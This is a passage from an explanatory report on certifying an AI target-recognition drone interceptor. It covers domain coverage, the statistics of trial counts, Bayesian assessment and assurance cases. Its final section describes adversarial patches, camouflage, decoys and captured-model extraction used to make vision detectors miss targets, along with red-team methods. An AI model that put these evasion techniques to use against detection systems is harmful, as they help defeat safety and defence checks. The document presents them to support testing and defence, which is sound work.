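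Pick any two values of different factors, such as "goose" and "dusk", and some cell contains both. But the light aeroplane meets fog only at night, so the plan would not reveal the fault at dusk. Covering every set of three values would take at least 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 cases, and finding that particular fault for certain would take all 180, since it depends on four values together. The assumption behind pairs is also shakier for trained models than for ordinary software, because a small change in the input can alter a model's output sharply. A sensible compromise would be to cover pairs for birds and every combination for crewed aircraft, where a mistake could kill someone. (Each case is a kind of encounter. How many times to repeat it is a separate matter.)

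The number of combinations grows very quickly as the divisions get finer. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The researchers divided the height difference between the aircraft into 100 bands, the pilot's own climb rate into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60, which makes 192,000 boxes. Their earlier work had produced 1.97 million rows of data, enough for about ten per box if spread evenly, but the rows fell into only 6,455 boxes, or 3.36%. The original scenarios had not been designed for coverage, and they clustered in the same boxes.

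Stefani and colleagues then removed combinations that they considered harmless. VerticalCAS is meant to prevent aircraft from coming within 100 feet of each other vertically. If the other aircraft flies level and the pilot can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute (about 53 feet a second), the largest height difference that can still become a conflict in $\tau$ seconds is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau)$$

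in feet, where 1,500 is the edge of the domain. With 10 seconds left, two aircraft more than about 633 feet apart cannot get close enough to matter. This rule, together with the removal of encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.62%. Coverage fell slightly, but the remaining gaps formed a list that testers could turn into new trials.

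The height rule is convincing because it rests on physics rather than on a guess about what is likely. However, it assumes that the other aircraft flies level, and that assumption also helped reduce the count from over 55 million. An authority would have to write level flight into the domain or ask for the larger count. Removing aircraft that are moving apart is more doubtful. A faulty system might advise a pilot who is safely climbing away to descend again, and the tests would never cover that case. An interceptor programme should be equally careful about deleting "light aeroplane in snow" because few pilots fly in snow.

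Even full coverage would prove fairly little. Stefani and colleagues count a box as covered once it contains one data point. They point out that this shows only that someone tested the region, not that the model behaved correctly there.

Even good results in every box don't settle the overall error rate, which also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the interceptor wrongly accepts 2% of non-targets in snow and 0.5% in other weather. In a test set that divides evenly among the four weather types, the rate is

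$$0.25 \times 2\% + 0.75 \times 0.5\% = 0.875\%$$

and the interceptor passes. In a January when 60% of encounters happen in snow, the rate is 1.4%, and it fails, although no crew has launched outside the domain. EASA therefore asks developers to check that data occur in the right proportions as well as that they cover the domain, and it wants systems to monitor both the range and the distribution of their inputs. For a weapon that nobody can monitor in flight, it is safer to require the 1% limit separately in each type of weather.

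### Outside the domain

The snowy January is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. This shift can happen without an opponent causing it. If conditions stay within the domain, the crew can still consult test results, but there may be none for conditions outside it.

Suppose the interceptor wrongly accepts 1% of non-targets inside its domain and 10% outside it, and that 20% of its encounters with non-targets fall outside. Its overall rate is

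$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

Encounters outside the domain are a fifth of the total but account for 2 of those 2.8 percentage points, or about 71% of the mistakes. Even if the error rate inside the domain were only 0.6%, the interceptor would exceed its 1% limit once about 4.3% of encounters, or 1 in 23, fell outside.

The 10% figure is illustrative, and the true rate can be much worse. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report, describes a test of an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Developers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its own estimate was 90%.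 He blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, said this sort of brittleness arises when the training data contain too much from one viewpoint and too little from others.

This is one general's spoken summary, and it does not give the number of trials. The angle and the number of missiles changed at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which did more harm. Military Times later dated the experiment to 2021 and wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions". Defense One described a test on data from a different sensor, which is less dramatic than "real conditions" suggests but arguably more worrying, because a change of viewpoint is so ordinary.

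The false confidence would matter a great deal on the interceptor. If the model mistakes a helicopter for a drone and gives every frame a score of 0.9, the running score passes the attack threshold of 0.7 on the seventh frame. With an ordinary video camera, that takes well under a second. Averaging over frames reduces random errors but not an error that every frame shares. A high score is therefore no evidence that the interceptor is still inside its domain.

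The Air Force could have caught its problem beforehand with a written limit. An operator can work out a sensor's angle without any AI, from where the sensor sits and where the aircraft flies. If the program's domain had included only oblique views of single missiles, the operator would have known from the angle alone that no test supported using the program with the second sensor.

Widening the domain is harder, because it requires pictures from the new viewpoint. Makers of self-driving cars can send out more cars with cameras, but armed forces may have many overhead images of a missile and very few from any other direction, and they can't easily take more. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images. EASA would prefer real-world test data, with synthetic data as a supplement. A certifying official would do well to ask which boxes in the coverage count contain only synthetic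 images, because a model that recognises a computer-generated helicopter in snow may not recognise a real one.

### Does war have a stable domain?

Many soldiers would find this approach optimistic. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability*, an article for the Australian Army's research centre, West, Keene and colleagues point out that the usual training method assumes data that are comprehensive and representative of the place of use. They write that this assumption "rarely holds" in defence, because the data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading. They conclude that armies need to retrain their models regularly, since the side that adapts more quickly has the advantage in war. Armies also face opponents who can exploit a model's stated conditions, a problem civil aviation does not have. An opponent who learns that the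 interceptors need 500 metres' visibility will wait to attack until visibility falls to 300 metres.

The objection is much stronger for objects than for light, weather and background. An opponent can choose to attack in fog, but these conditions still vary within a limited range that testers can explore in advance, and a base can look up how many foggy days it has each year. However, an opponent can also build a drone that looks like nothing in the test set, or disguise one as a goose. The object row of the interceptor's domain will therefore go out of date, so it needs an expiry date and tests against deliberate countermeasures.

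Defenders of written domains reply that a commander with one at least knows when not to use the system. They are right, though holding back may also do harm. If drones approach when visibility is 300 metres, the commander knows that no test supports the 1-in-100 figure in such weather. He could use guns instead, or clear the area of crewed aircraft and launch anyway, accepting that the interceptors may hit some geese. Without a written domain, he would probably launch, believing that the figure still held.

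The written limit also protects an official who refuses to let the model be used. When the record lists a "risk of inaction", the official can cite a tested limit on visibility, which is a much stronger reason than general unease about AI.

Such instructions fit into the Department of Defense's concept of employment, the plan for how a unit will use a system. The department's guidebook on testing AI stresses that the plan and the system have to develop together. The 2023 directive already requires weapons to keep to an intended time and area. A domain would add limits on light, weather, background and objects, and the plan would set out what crews should do at each limit.

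The reply fails if the domain becomes too narrow. Makers who struggle to meet the 1% limit can always drop night and fog from the domain. If daylight lasts half the time and 15% of daylight hours are foggy, what remains is

$$0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.425$$

or about 43% of the hours in a year. The interceptor would then meet its claim and leave the base without a certified defence for more than half the time, and the opponent would soon notice. An authority should therefore ask for the share of likely attacks that fall inside the domain along with the error rate, and should keep the exact limits secret.

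## How much testing a claim about a frozen model needs

Suppose testers fly the interceptor at 50 non-targets, all inside its operational design domain, and it turns away from every one. A model that wrongly accepts 1 non-target in 50 would produce the same clean record about 36% of the time. Before certifying the model, an official needs a record long enough that luck is unlikely to explain it.

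### Counting clean trials

Let $p$ be the model's true wrong-acceptance rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians conventionally reject a rate at 95% confidence when it would produce such a record no more than 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. The exact number of clean trials needed is 299 for the interceptor's limit of 1%, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Doctors use the same rule in reverse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that after $n$ operations without a given complication, its risk could still be as high as $3/n$.

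"95% confidence" means that a model with a true rate of 1% or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The chance that a model that has passed is good enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the model was to be good enough before the test.

The test can also reject good models. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gets through 299 trials without an error only 22% of the time. Testers can reduce this problem by allowing some errors and flying more trials:

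| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 0.5% model passes | Chance that a 0.1% model passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

Makers who want to pass reliably therefore need a model several times better than the limit. Testers also have to choose the number of trials and allowed errors before the first flight. If they plan for 299 clean trials, see one error, and then extend the test to 473 trials, a model with a true error rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

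The error rate for one kind of object can be much higher than the overall rate. If 15 of the 299 non-targets are crewed aircraft, the clean record rules out only a wrong-acceptance rate above 18% for aircraft. An authority that demanded 299 clean trials in each of the domain's 180 combinations would need 53,820 flights, of which 43,056 would test for wrong acceptances and 10,764, flown against hostile drones, would test for misses. At an illustrative $30,000 a flight, 299 trials would cost about $9 million and 53,820 would cost about $1.6 billion. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% in every combination would almost certainly make at least one mistake in the larger programme, so the authority would also have to drop its demand for a spotless record.

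### What the 299 trials assume

The formula treats each trial as a fresh draw. Thirty flights past the same flock of geese on the same afternoon are closer to one draw repeated thirty times. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe such runs with two numbers: the failure rate $x$, and the chance $\lambda$ that a failure follows another failure. The chance of a clean record is then

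$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

When $\lambda = x$, this reduces to the earlier formula. If the interceptor has a true failure rate of 1% but half its failures follow another failure ($\lambda = 0.5$), it passes 299 trials 22% of the time, and the testers need 591 trials to bring that chance back down to 5%. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it passes 299 trials 73% of the time. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, warns that ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. Testers can reduce the correlation by spreading flights over different days, animals, aircraft and production units.

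Thousands of camera frames from one flight should not be counted as thousands of independent tests, because the model can fail on many of them for the same reason. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyzes an aircraft system that warns pilots about "no entry" signs while taxiing. The system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6. The safety target is fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. If the model misses a sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the system misses about 0.5 signs in 10,000. But if the model misses a sign in all 12 images whenever it misses it in one, for example because the sign is muddy, the system misses 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the target. Pai also calculates that testers need 26,393 independent samples to measure the model's error rate to within 1.2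 percentage points at very high confidence. A few hundred taxi runs would supply that many images, but far fewer independent samples.

The same difficulty arises in robotics. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) derives limits on how often a robot will fail to detect an unsafe area, and identifies correlation between observations as the key technical concern. For the interceptor, it is safe to count each complete encounter as one unit.

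The trials must also resemble use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. Testers therefore have to draw encounters at random in the proportions the base expects. The 20-case plan that covers every pair of conditions is good for finding faults, but its results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

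Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout testing. If the maker retrains the model after trial 200, the count goes back to zero unless there is a separate argument for keeping the earlier results. Even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Safety precautions can also change the system under test. Flying an armed interceptor at an occupied aeroplane is too dangerous, so testers may lock the interceptor's controls or make it pass 50 metres to one side. The camera then doesn't capture the last second of a real approach, and the testers need another way to test that part.

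All of this assumes that testers notice mistakes. In their later paper, Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who begins 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 uses and needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor suspects even slightly that results come in runs, a growing clean record first raises their confidence and eventually lowers it, because a very long clean record starts to suggest easy tests or faulty recording. In some cases, a few isolated failures support more confidence than none. Confidence does not fall this way for software simple enough that it might contain no faults, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown logic, but a trained camera model is not that simple. A sensible check is to fly a deliberately bad model in some of the trials and confirm that the test team catches it.

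### Claims that testing cannot reach

Many civil systems have far stricter targets than the 1% limit, and the number of trials needed grows in proportion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Ten thousand copies running together would still take about 114 years to produce one failure.

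Finding and fixing faults does not avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli used failure data from an experimental program to estimate that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The remaining faults are the rare ones, so each takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

A weapon could also carry two different models and attack only if both accept the target. If each wrongly accepts 1% of non-targets, and their mistakes are independent, the pair wrongly accepts 0.01%. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 separately written versions of a program were run on a million inputs and shared far more errors than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, and two camera models trained on similar pictures will probably have trouble with the same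 helicopter, so testers have to measure the pair as one system.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

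In a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND had asked whether a maker can justify mass use before it begins, not whether cars already in mass use have proved safe. His reply applies more strongly to the interceptor, because a car company can release its product cautiously and count the crashes, while the army gets little of this evidence from weapons that destroy themselves and their recordings.

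The makers can do enough testing to support the interceptor's overall claim, but they may not be able to do enough to support a sensible claim about crewed aircraft. Killing the occupants of 1 in every 100 light aeroplanes encountered would be unacceptable. If the authority asked for 1 in 100,000, the makers would need 299,572 encounters with crewed aircraft without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the idea that their earlier work set one numerical limit for all software. The claim that testers can support depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it, and how much confidence the authority wants.

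### Simulation

A computer can simulate 300,000 encounters for far less money than an air force would spend flying them. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had eased the shortage of trials, but argued that the doubt shifts to whether the simulated environment and the automatic checking of answers can be trusted.

Testers usually check a simulator by flying some encounters for real, recreating each one in the simulator, and comparing the decisions. If the interceptor makes no mistakes in simulation, the dangerous disagreement is one where the simulated interceptor turns away and the real one attacks. To show at 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 encounter in 100, testers need 299 real flights without a case of it. Those flights are already enough to prove the 1% claim without simulation, so simulation saves no live trials for the overall claim if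 the authority wants the simulator validated to the same standard. For the 1-in-100,000 claim about aircraft, validating the simulator by comparison alone would again take about 300,000 flights.

Simulation is still useful because it can search all 180 combinations for failures, which testers can use to choose the next real flights. It can also repeat an encounter hundreds of times, changing the approach angle slightly each time. An authority can reasonably accept simulated evidence for differences that physics describes well, such as the geometry of an approach. The authority should be much more doubtful of simulated evidence about wet lenses and sun glare, because the simulator's programmers may have left out the detail that causes the model to fail.

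### What the makers knew beforehand

Assessors already know something about the interceptor before a trial starts, and Bayesian statistics can use that knowledge. The assessor states how confident they are before the trials, and a formula updates that confidence with the results. Conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious version of this method, requires only one or two modest beliefs from the assessor and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them about everything else.

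Say the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the true wrong-acceptance rate is 0.1% or lower. The pessimistic assumption is that if this belief is wrong, the rate is at the 1% limit, the failing value hardest to expose. After $n$ clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the interceptor meets its claim is

$$\frac{\theta\,(0.999)^n}{\theta\,(0.999)^n+(1-\theta)\,(0.99)^n}$$

The starting confidence could come from the maker's history. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all of $k$ earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(k+1)/(k+2)$. Putting that into the formula gives the number of clean trials needed to reach 95%:

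| Earlier models, all of which reached 0.1% | Starting confidence | Clean trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 326 |
| 2 | 75% | 204 |
| 8 | 90% | 83 |

A good history could save more than 200 flights, but it is hard to establish. Showing that a single earlier model reached a 0.1% failure rate takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and few makers will have done that eight times. The earlier projects also have to be similar to the new one, because an assessor can learn little about a model that recognises geese from one that recognises ships. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity for software.

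*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different starting beliefs, each meant to express no opinion, can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failures have been observed. For the interceptor's 1% limit, one common choice (a uniform distribution over all possible failure rates) requires 298 trials without a failure, while another (the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates) requires about 190. An official should therefore ask for the starting belief and the evidence for it in writing before the results arrive.

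Commanders may care less about the rate of wrong attacks than about the chance of getting through the coming season without one. An interceptor force that wrongly attacks 1% of the non-targets it meets, and meets 100 a year, has only a 37% chance of getting through the year without a wrong attack. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case values for the probability that software will run without failure in future. Such a value would help a commander decide whether to clear the local airspace.

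### Proving small properties

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design has some property for every possible input, which gives more certainty about that property than any number of test flights could. In the interceptor, for example, each frame's score is at most 1 and the memory starts at 0, so after $t$ frames the running score can be at most $1-0.8^t$. That is 0.67 after five frames and 0.74 after six. Since the interceptor attacks only when the running score is above 0.7, it cannot attack in the first five frames, whatever the camera records. Engineers could also prove that the software never passes directly from transit to attack.

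Nobody can prove the 1% claim this way, because nobody has a mathematical definition of every picture of a light aeroplane. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that any proof is about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which the real product may not match. For example, the proof about the first five frames fails if a software fault leaves the previous test's score in memory.

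Several recent projects therefore measure the model's errors statistically and use proof for the rest. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set a margin that a new error will stay within with a stated probability. It then uses the vehicle's known dynamics to calculate where the vehicle could end up given errors of that size. Perception errors often depend on the situation, so the method sets different margins for different states. If the interceptor's camera misjudged distance by up to 2 metres at close range and 20 metres far away, a single margin covering both would be needlessly wide at close range. This approach could help show that, if the interceptor decides to turn, the turn will take it clear of an aeroplane.

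These guarantees depend on the quality of the data behind them. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proves a safety theorem for vision-based systems, but the theorem requires test runs drawn independently from the same conditions the system will face in use. The guarantees can also weaken as the system runs for longer. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) derives a lower bound of $(\beta\gamma)^H$ on the chance that a system with an onboard filter that blocks unsafe actions stays safe for $H$ steps. Here $\beta$ is the chance that the filter picks an acceptable action, and $\gamma$ is the chance that such an action keeps the system safe. With both at 99.9%, the bound over 100 steps is only 82%, and it holds only if the estimates of the perception errors are right.

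### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a written argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it, so that a reviewer can challenge each step. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides a pattern for assurance cases for machine-learning components. Developers start from the system's safety requirements, work through the model's data, training and verification, and finish with its installation in the whole system, writing an argument at each stage.

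The interceptor's case might rest on four statements: the trials matched real use, the testers recorded every mistake, the flight version is the tested version, and 299 trials were clean. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. A reviewer who sees "95% confidence" beside the last statement may easily miss this. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that people usually combined different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly, and in 2011 that following recommended development practices still did not guarantee a reliable system. An assurance case makes weak steps easier to find, but even a persuasive one cannot replace missing trials.

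The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook for developmental testers says that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components". Models are opaque and sensitive to small changes in input, their outputs depend in complicated ways on the training data, and developers change the systems quickly. These factors limit how far testers can generalise from particular results.

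That is a good reason not to attempt exhaustive testing, but random sampling does not require it. Just as a pollster can estimate a country's opinion without asking every citizen, 299 properly drawn encounters can support a claim about an average rate even if nobody understands the model's parameters. They cannot show that the model is safe in a particular rare situation, such as a helicopter in snow at night. The guidebook recommends using formal methods to complement physical tests and involving testers while developers are still building the model.

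It also tells testers to help write requirements that can be tested in practice, not only in principle. "Never attacks a crewed aircraft" fails that standard, and so does a limit of 1 in 100,000 if the programme can run only 500 flights. The army would do better to acknowledge before development that it can't test such requirements, and to rely on a safeguard it can check, such as forbidding launches until air traffic control has cleared crewed aircraft from the area.

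## Testing against an opponent who responds, and setting an expiry date

The interceptor's claim rests on 299 clean trials, using encounters that testers draw at random in the proportions the base expects. Opponents instead look for situations in which the interceptor fails and create them as often as they can.

### How an opponent changes the odds

The share of hostile drones that the model misses is an average over conditions:

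$$M = \sum_i w_i m_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of drones that arrive in condition $i$, and $m_i$ is the share of those that the model misses. In ordinary testing, the weights come from weather records and past traffic. In war, the opponent sets them and can push $M$ up towards the largest $m_i$. The interceptor's domain has 36 combinations of light, weather and background for hostile drones. Suppose the model catches every drone in 35 of them and misses every drone in the last. If all 36 are equally common, the model misses only 2.8% of drones, which looks good. If the opponent finds the bad combination and attacks only in those conditions, the model misses every drone.

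Interceptors with the same parameters have the same blind spots. Suppose the interceptors miss 10% of drones on average, and 20 drones attack together, with one interceptor sent against each. If the misses are independent, the chance that all 20 drones get through is 1 in $10^{20}$. But if the 10% arises because one raid in ten uses a countermeasure that always works, the chance is 1 in 10. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, so an official also needs to know whether the misses are independent or share a cause.

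Opponents can find a blind spot by trial and error, or they can study a captured unit. Capture may be easy, because an interceptor that rejects its object comes down on empty ground, perhaps intact. Whoever recovers it may be able to extract the parameters that the other 499 share, and could then run the model on any number of pictures without anyone at the base noticing. Security researchers call this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, where an attacker sees only how the system behaves from outside.

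Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, assumed white-box access when they tried to hide cars from an overhead camera. They consider this assumption realistic where the detector comes from public code, or where an attacker can obtain and reverse-engineer one. White-box access is also the worst case for the defender. They attacked a detector they had trained themselves, so their work does not show how hard it is to extract a model from captured hardware. A release decision should still assume that an attacker will extract the model.

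### Boxes, tyres and painted bombers

Published countermeasures against machine vision include concealment, decoys, changes to a target's appearance, and interference with sensors.

In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, of a robot trained to detect people. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats the story. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the robot so that its developers could train it. On the seventh, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. According to Phil Root of DARPA, the robot detected none of the eight.

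A robot that detected even 31% of such attempts would miss eight in a row only about 5% of the time if the attempts were independent (they weren't quite, because some of the Marines worked in pairs). A handful of attempts by inventive people was therefore enough to show that the robot could not do its job, although showing that it could would take hundreds of random trials. The account is one official's recollection of an experimental system, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The more lasting lesson is that six days of training on people walking taught the robot to recognise people who walk.

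Russia changed the appearance of its bombers more cheaply. Satellite images from August 2023 show a Tu-95 at Engels air base with car tyres across its wings. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but she gave no failure rate and did not say that any missile had missed because of the tyres. The missiles discussed in the article match infrared images against a stored library, and tyres may not affect them in the same way as a trained camera model.

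Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, probably as decoys. Decoys get harder to make as detection systems use more kinds of evidence. The War Zone quotes General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, as saying that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, and that a decoy would have to imitate an aircraft's signature and "pattern of life".

Opponents also adapt to sensor interference. Ukraine jams the satellite navigation of Russia's Geran attack drones. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, citing a Ukrainian defence adviser, that some of the drones now compare the ground below with stored images of terrain. If so, the jammers have become less useful even though they still work as they did in testing.

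### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes. Ukraine was attacking supply roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front with drones, including the American Hornet, which has AI-assisted targeting. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says the stripes make a truck look unlike the images used to train the targeting model. He expected any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life" because developers would retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians would then repaint, and the cycle would start again. By the time RFE/RL published, a truck with a swirling black-and-white pattern had already appeared.

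The photographs show that Russia changed its paint twice within a short period, but not that either pattern saved a truck. Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, said Ukraine was "continuously adapting" but declined to give specifics. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check the claim without measured hit rates for striped and plain trucks.

The paint may not matter much at present. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian account of reporting in *The Telegraph*, quotes the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express as arguing that the paint will have little effect while human operators help choose targets. An operator with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes. Brave1 likewise says a human always authorises a strike.

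The effect of paint also depends on the model's task. VPK.name's *«Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ»*, a Russian repost of a report by the British outlet Forces News, describes drones whose operator marks a target before jamming cuts the link. The onboard computer stores the target's outline, colour and texture, and follows whatever matches. If a truck already has stripes painted on it, the computer stores them with the rest of its appearance, so the paint should not disrupt this kind of tracking. Paint could still fool a model that has to classify the object itself, as the interceptor's does.

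Ukraine therefore offers good evidence that opponents try new measures within weeks, but little public evidence of how often those measures work.

### What happens when researchers print the patterns

Most of the measured evidence comes from research on adversarial patterns, which are designs computed to make a model fail. Du and colleagues printed such patterns, placed them on car roofs or on the ground around cars, and photographed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. Without a pattern, the detector scored the cars above 0.9. In the examples they show, roof patterns reduced two cars' scores to 0.32 and 0.40, and a ground pattern reduced another's to 0.29, all below the 0.5 threshold the researchers used for detection.

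Results in simulation can point to the wrong countermeasure. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that ground patterns worked best on a computer, cutting scores by 86%, compared with 73% for roof patterns. In photographs of a real street, cars with roof patterns kept between 20% and 34% of their normal score, while cars with ground patterns kept 43% or 75%. (The physical results are credited to earlier work, and the sites and heights match those of Du and colleagues, so this is probably one experiment and not two.)

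Woo and Lee also tested a random roof pattern as a control. In simulation, it cut a standard measure of the detector's accuracy from 56% to 20%, while the computed pattern cut it to 6%. They attribute the damage mainly to the computed design, but by this measure the random pattern produced about 72% of the same drop.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) used same-size controls throughout and reached a similar conclusion about detectors. Their printed decals had no detectable effect when seen from the air, but the test was too small to rule out a success rate as high as 13.3%, and their simulation had predicted 12.1%. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the decals don't work.

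Ground-level tests show that the effect of a printed adversarial pattern depends on conditions. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector on a car moving at about 7 km/h recognised, with confidence above 0.9, a pedestrian holding blank paper, but missed the same person completely when the paper carried the pattern. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a detector's precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance to a printed pattern grew from 0 to 9 metres. Two defences removed the pattern's effect, but another tended to mistake people for patterns. Some results described as "real-world" come from scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for example, used 1:24 model cars.

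In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four recent, commercially available car models, with only black-box access. They drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful combinations were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and one used an attack that had worked only 18.9% of the time in its original paper.

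The 28 failures are less reassuring than a product team might think. Three failed runs rule out only a success rate above about 63%, by the same arithmetic that gave 299 trials for the interceptor. An opponent also needs only one attack that works. If every car of the vulnerable model runs the same software, the two successful attacks probably work on all of them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the attacks' low success rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least 60 seconds after it disappeared, so an attacker had to hide it at every moment when the car could have detected it. The interceptor's running score gives similar protection. Suppose a pattern holds the score at 0.35 and then stops working as the viewing angle changes. Five clear frames at 0.9 each bring the score to 0.72, above the attack threshold of 0.7. But this memory helps only against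 hiding, since seven drone-like frames are enough to make the interceptor attack a light aeroplane.

### Red teams

A red team is a group that tries to defeat a system before its release. The Pentagon's 2023 directive already calls for tests against adaptive adversaries, and a red team is the obvious way to supply such an adversary. The interceptor's red team should test it twice, first with only what an opponent could see from outside the base and then with a full copy of the model. The difference between the two results indicates how much the army loses when an opponent recovers an interceptor.

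If the team covers a drone with a computed pattern, it should also fly the drone with a plain cover of the same size as a control, to learn whether the pattern itself had any effect. It should confirm simulation results in flight and count missed drones separately from wrong attacks. It should also withhold some countermeasures from the developers, for the same reason that testers withhold test data.

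*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents computed patterns that resemble ordinary military camouflage, so that defence organisations can probe their own detectors. It evaluates the patterns on image collections and on four versions of a widely used family of detectors. A red team could plausibly start with these patterns, but would still have to print them and fly past them.

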